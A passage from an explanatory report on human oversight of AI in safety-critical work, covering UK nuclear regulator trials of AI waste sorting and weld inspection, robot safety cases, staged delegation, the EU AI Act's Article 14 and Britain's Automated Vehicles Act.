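This assumption would be severe for the waste cell. If the classifier sent all 100 dangerous items a year to the wrong drum, and the operator missed them at the average rate for all dangerous items, the operator would miss ten. The interlock would let through 1% of those, or 0.1 a year, ten times the limit. The site would then need a much better interlock, or walls between the drums and a limit on fires that spread instead of on misplacements.

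The assumption covers items that nobody thought to test, though it may seem wasteful when tests show that the classifier is usually right. For the glovebox, the participants' main proposal was a container strong enough to withstand any force the arm could produce. The safety case would then no longer depend on how often the AI chooses a bad movement.

They gave the operator a small role and plenty of time to perform it. The operator should be needed only if the AI fails, and by then the system should already have put itself into a safe state. The operator can then decide whether to restart it, repair it or recover the material. By contrast, when a driver has to take over a moving car, the car becomes safe only if the driver acts.

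ONR and the Environment Agency also recommend giving AI more authority in phases. It might first advise a person, then make decisions that a person checks, and only later act unchecked. The participants wanted users to begin with a "spirit of distrust" and challenge the AI's output, although they recognised that operators might have to justify overruling it. That requirement could weaken the check. If the waste operator had to write a page explaining each refusal and nothing for each approval, they would probably refuse fewer items.

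### Waste, welds and sludge

The second trial was more like the invented waste cell. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes AI that would pick out certain items of radioactive waste for separate treatment, a job that people now do by eye. A gamma detector, which contains no AI, would then check the radioactivity of those items. The AI currently detects about 80% of the items it should. The existing manual process, which also includes gamma checks, has sent no waste to the wrong place, and the aim is to sort faster while keeping that record.

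Pairing the gamma detector with a camera is sensible because the detector measures something the camera can't. But checking the items that the AI selects will not find the ones it overlooks. If the AI misses one item in five, everything it leaves behind needs a separate check. It is also hard to use the manual record of no errors as a target without knowing how many items it covers.

ONR's *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), which proposes the trial, mentions an operator's independent check of the AI's sorting as one possible arrangement. The check may not be independent if the operator sees the AI's answer first.

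In a second example, AI would examine X-ray images of welds and flag those with serious defects. A radiographer would review every flagged image but only a sample of the ones the AI cleared. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% chance of detecting a serious defect, shown with 95% confidence. A developer could demonstrate this modest rate with a test in which the AI detects all 29 of 29 known defects.

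The sample protects few individual welds. Suppose the AI clears two defective welds among 1,000, and the radiographer rechecks a random 5% of the cleared images. The sample has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of the two defective welds. Over several years, such samples could show the company whether the AI was getting worse. They are therefore useful for checking assumptions during operation, but a safety case should not also count them as a layer of protection for each weld.

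In a third example, a person makes the final decision. An AI would watch drops of radioactive sludge fall, estimate how runny the sludge is, and advise an operator how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary goal is for the AI to assess at least two drops correctly in every set of three. That accuracy could be enough if the operator can judge the sludge in some other way, but an operator who has only the AI's estimate has little basis for rejecting it.

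ONR found no fundamental reason these designs would be incompatible with British nuclear regulation, but it had limited information and did not approve any of them. It recommends strict controls while a system's reliability is uncertain, and allows operators to relax some of them if experience shows they are unnecessary. To keep that option, operators may have to design the plant so that they can add or remove checks later. Operators will face pressure to remove checks, because the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which owns Britain's old nuclear sites, estimates that autonomous sorting could save more than £400 million.

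### A robot in a storage pond

A safety case can sometimes avoid depending on the reliability of either the AI or the operator. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, imagine a small robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel. The main hazard they consider is a collision with the pond's walls or contents, and they offer two ways to deal with it.

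The simpler method surrounds the robot with whiskers. When a whisker touches something, it presses a switch that cuts the power to the propellers. An engineer can estimate how often whiskers and switches fail, regardless of the software that steers the robot. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that a site could use this method now. Its drawback is that the robot can only stop, even when an intelligent one might have steered around the obstacle. The robot must also avoid touching things too often, because the switches would wear out and operators might start to ignore or disable them.

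In the more ambitious method, the robot has an image classifier and a separate collision sensor, such as ultrasound. If either detects an obstacle, a set of explicit rules chooses how to avoid it. The classifier can therefore add a warning but cannot cancel one from the sensor. Engineers could prove that the rules always choose a suitable action, and a timer could stop the robot if the action came too late. The software tools for doing this to the standard a nuclear site requires did not yet exist when the method was proposed.

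Neither method relies on a person to notice an obstacle. That seems right for a collision at the edge of a pond, since the robot may be too close to stop by the time someone has understood the picture. But the authors assumed that an earlier study had already found an autonomous robot necessary. In a real case, engineers would use that study to compare an autonomous robot with a remotely controlled one or a fixed camera.

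### Delegating in stages

Most sites can hand decisions over from a person to a machine gradually. The RAIN hub's white paper, *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, describes a common route in which a site starts with a remotely controlled robot, whose operator makes all the important decisions, and then hands those decisions over to software in small groups.

The RAIN white paper recommends first studying how the operator does the job safely, including any unwritten habits. The software should initially copy this approach. Once designers have shown that the copy is acceptably safe, they can add improvements that only a machine could manage, such as faster movements. For the decisions that matter most to safety, they can first build a system that only gives advice, and use it to test the software's reasoning before it controls anything. The white paper also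 advises against systems that keep learning in operation unless there is no alternative, because the system in use would no longer be the one the site had tested.

In the waste cell, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Who chooses the drum | What the site can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Operator, while the classifier runs unseen | Which items each of them gets wrong |
| Advice | Operator, who sees the classifier's label | How far the label changes the operator's choice |
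| Approval | Robot proposes and operator judges first | How often they disagree |
| Delegation | Robot and interlock | Whether error rates stay within the limit |

The remote-control stage is the best time to measure shared blind spots, because the operator still has all their skill and the classifier can't influence them. The site would need dummy items as well as real waste, since the classifier makes only two dangerous errors a year. If the site skipped this stage and started with advice, it couldn't tell whether the operator agreed with a wrong label because the item was hard or because they had seen the label.

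Good results at one stage do not prove that the next stage is safe. An adviser that gives dangerous advice one time in 50 may cause no accidents while an alert expert makes the decisions. The site's managers may then remove the expert because there have been no accidents. They should instead count how many of the adviser's errors the expert corrected, because similar errors will reach the interlock once the expert is gone.

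Remote control is useful as a backup only if somebody can still operate the robot well, so the site has to include the cost of regular practice when it estimates what delegation will save.

### European rules on oversight

The law may require a person's involvement in a decision even when a risk analysis finds it unnecessary. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This legal category includes many uses in employment, education and essential services. As Crick (2026) summarises in *Human rights in the loop*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. Where appropriate, they must also be able to disregard, override or stop the system.

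The article does not require a person to approve every output, and oversight should be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A maker could therefore use the procedure above to decide what kind of oversight to provide. But oversight can meet the article's requirements and still fail. A stop button provides the required way to stop the machine, but nearly one response in five may come too late, as in the earlier robot arm example.

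In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties, which were originally due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the same amendment moved machinery, including robots, to the part of the Act for products that have their own safety rules, because the EU wanted to avoid an overlap with its separate machinery regulation. Article 14 will therefore probably not apply directly to a sorting robot in a European factory, although the EU can write similar requirements into the machinery rules. The invented waste cell is in Britain, where ONR's licence conditions and ALARP would apply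 instead.

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies exactly how companies should carry out human oversight or who should do it. This describes the practical problem fairly, but a detailed rule could make it worse. If the law required a named reviewer for each output, companies would have to pay for one even where a sensor would catch more errors.

### Britain's unmonitored cars

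Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a vehicle to travel autonomously, which means that its equipment controls it and nobody is watching it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. To be authorised as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to do this safely and legally, which the government will judge against the "careful and competent" standard.

The Act provides for two kinds of journey. In the first, a person in the car must be ready to take over when the car signals, but does not have to watch the road until then and is generally not liable for how the car drives itself. In the second, nobody in the car has to be able to drive, and a licensed company is responsible for the journey. In the procedure's terms, Parliament has let the machine make the decisions that leave only seconds to react and given the slower ones to people.

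The difference from the AI Act is smaller than it looks. The EU also regulates cars mainly through its vehicle approval rules, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly. Both approaches also allow for people who help without watching constantly, such as remote staff who give guidance to a stopped car.

### More than a person's presence

Neither law would fix an ineffective check. In a report published on 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, explains that the committee was discussing automated decisions about people, such as those on benefits. The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that was not simply shaped by the system's output.

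The waste operator who judges each item before seeing the label would come close to this standard, but the one who approves labels with a 60% miss rate would not, even though both are present for every placement. Crick adds that reviewers need permission to act on their judgement and the practical power to do so in the time available, which is essentially premise 4.

Some evidence suggests that governments have relied on a human reviewer's presence alone. Crick cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that these policies often depend on people doing things that research suggests they can't do reliably, and that the policies can give false reassurance about a flawed system. A review of written policies can't show how well individual reviewers perform, but it does show that policymakers assumed a miss rate for many of these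 rules without measuring it.

Decisions about people also differ from decisions about batteries because the person affected, such as someone refused a benefit, can object and may know facts that neither the software nor the reviewer has. Crick therefore wants people in this position to know that AI played a part and to have an effective way to challenge the result. An appeal can correct an error the reviewer missed, if the harm is reversible and the person has the time and help to appeal.

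The committee also recommended an AI bill that would require prior approval for high-risk systems. Its recommendations have no legal force. The campaign group Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the government made no commitments by the deadline for its response.
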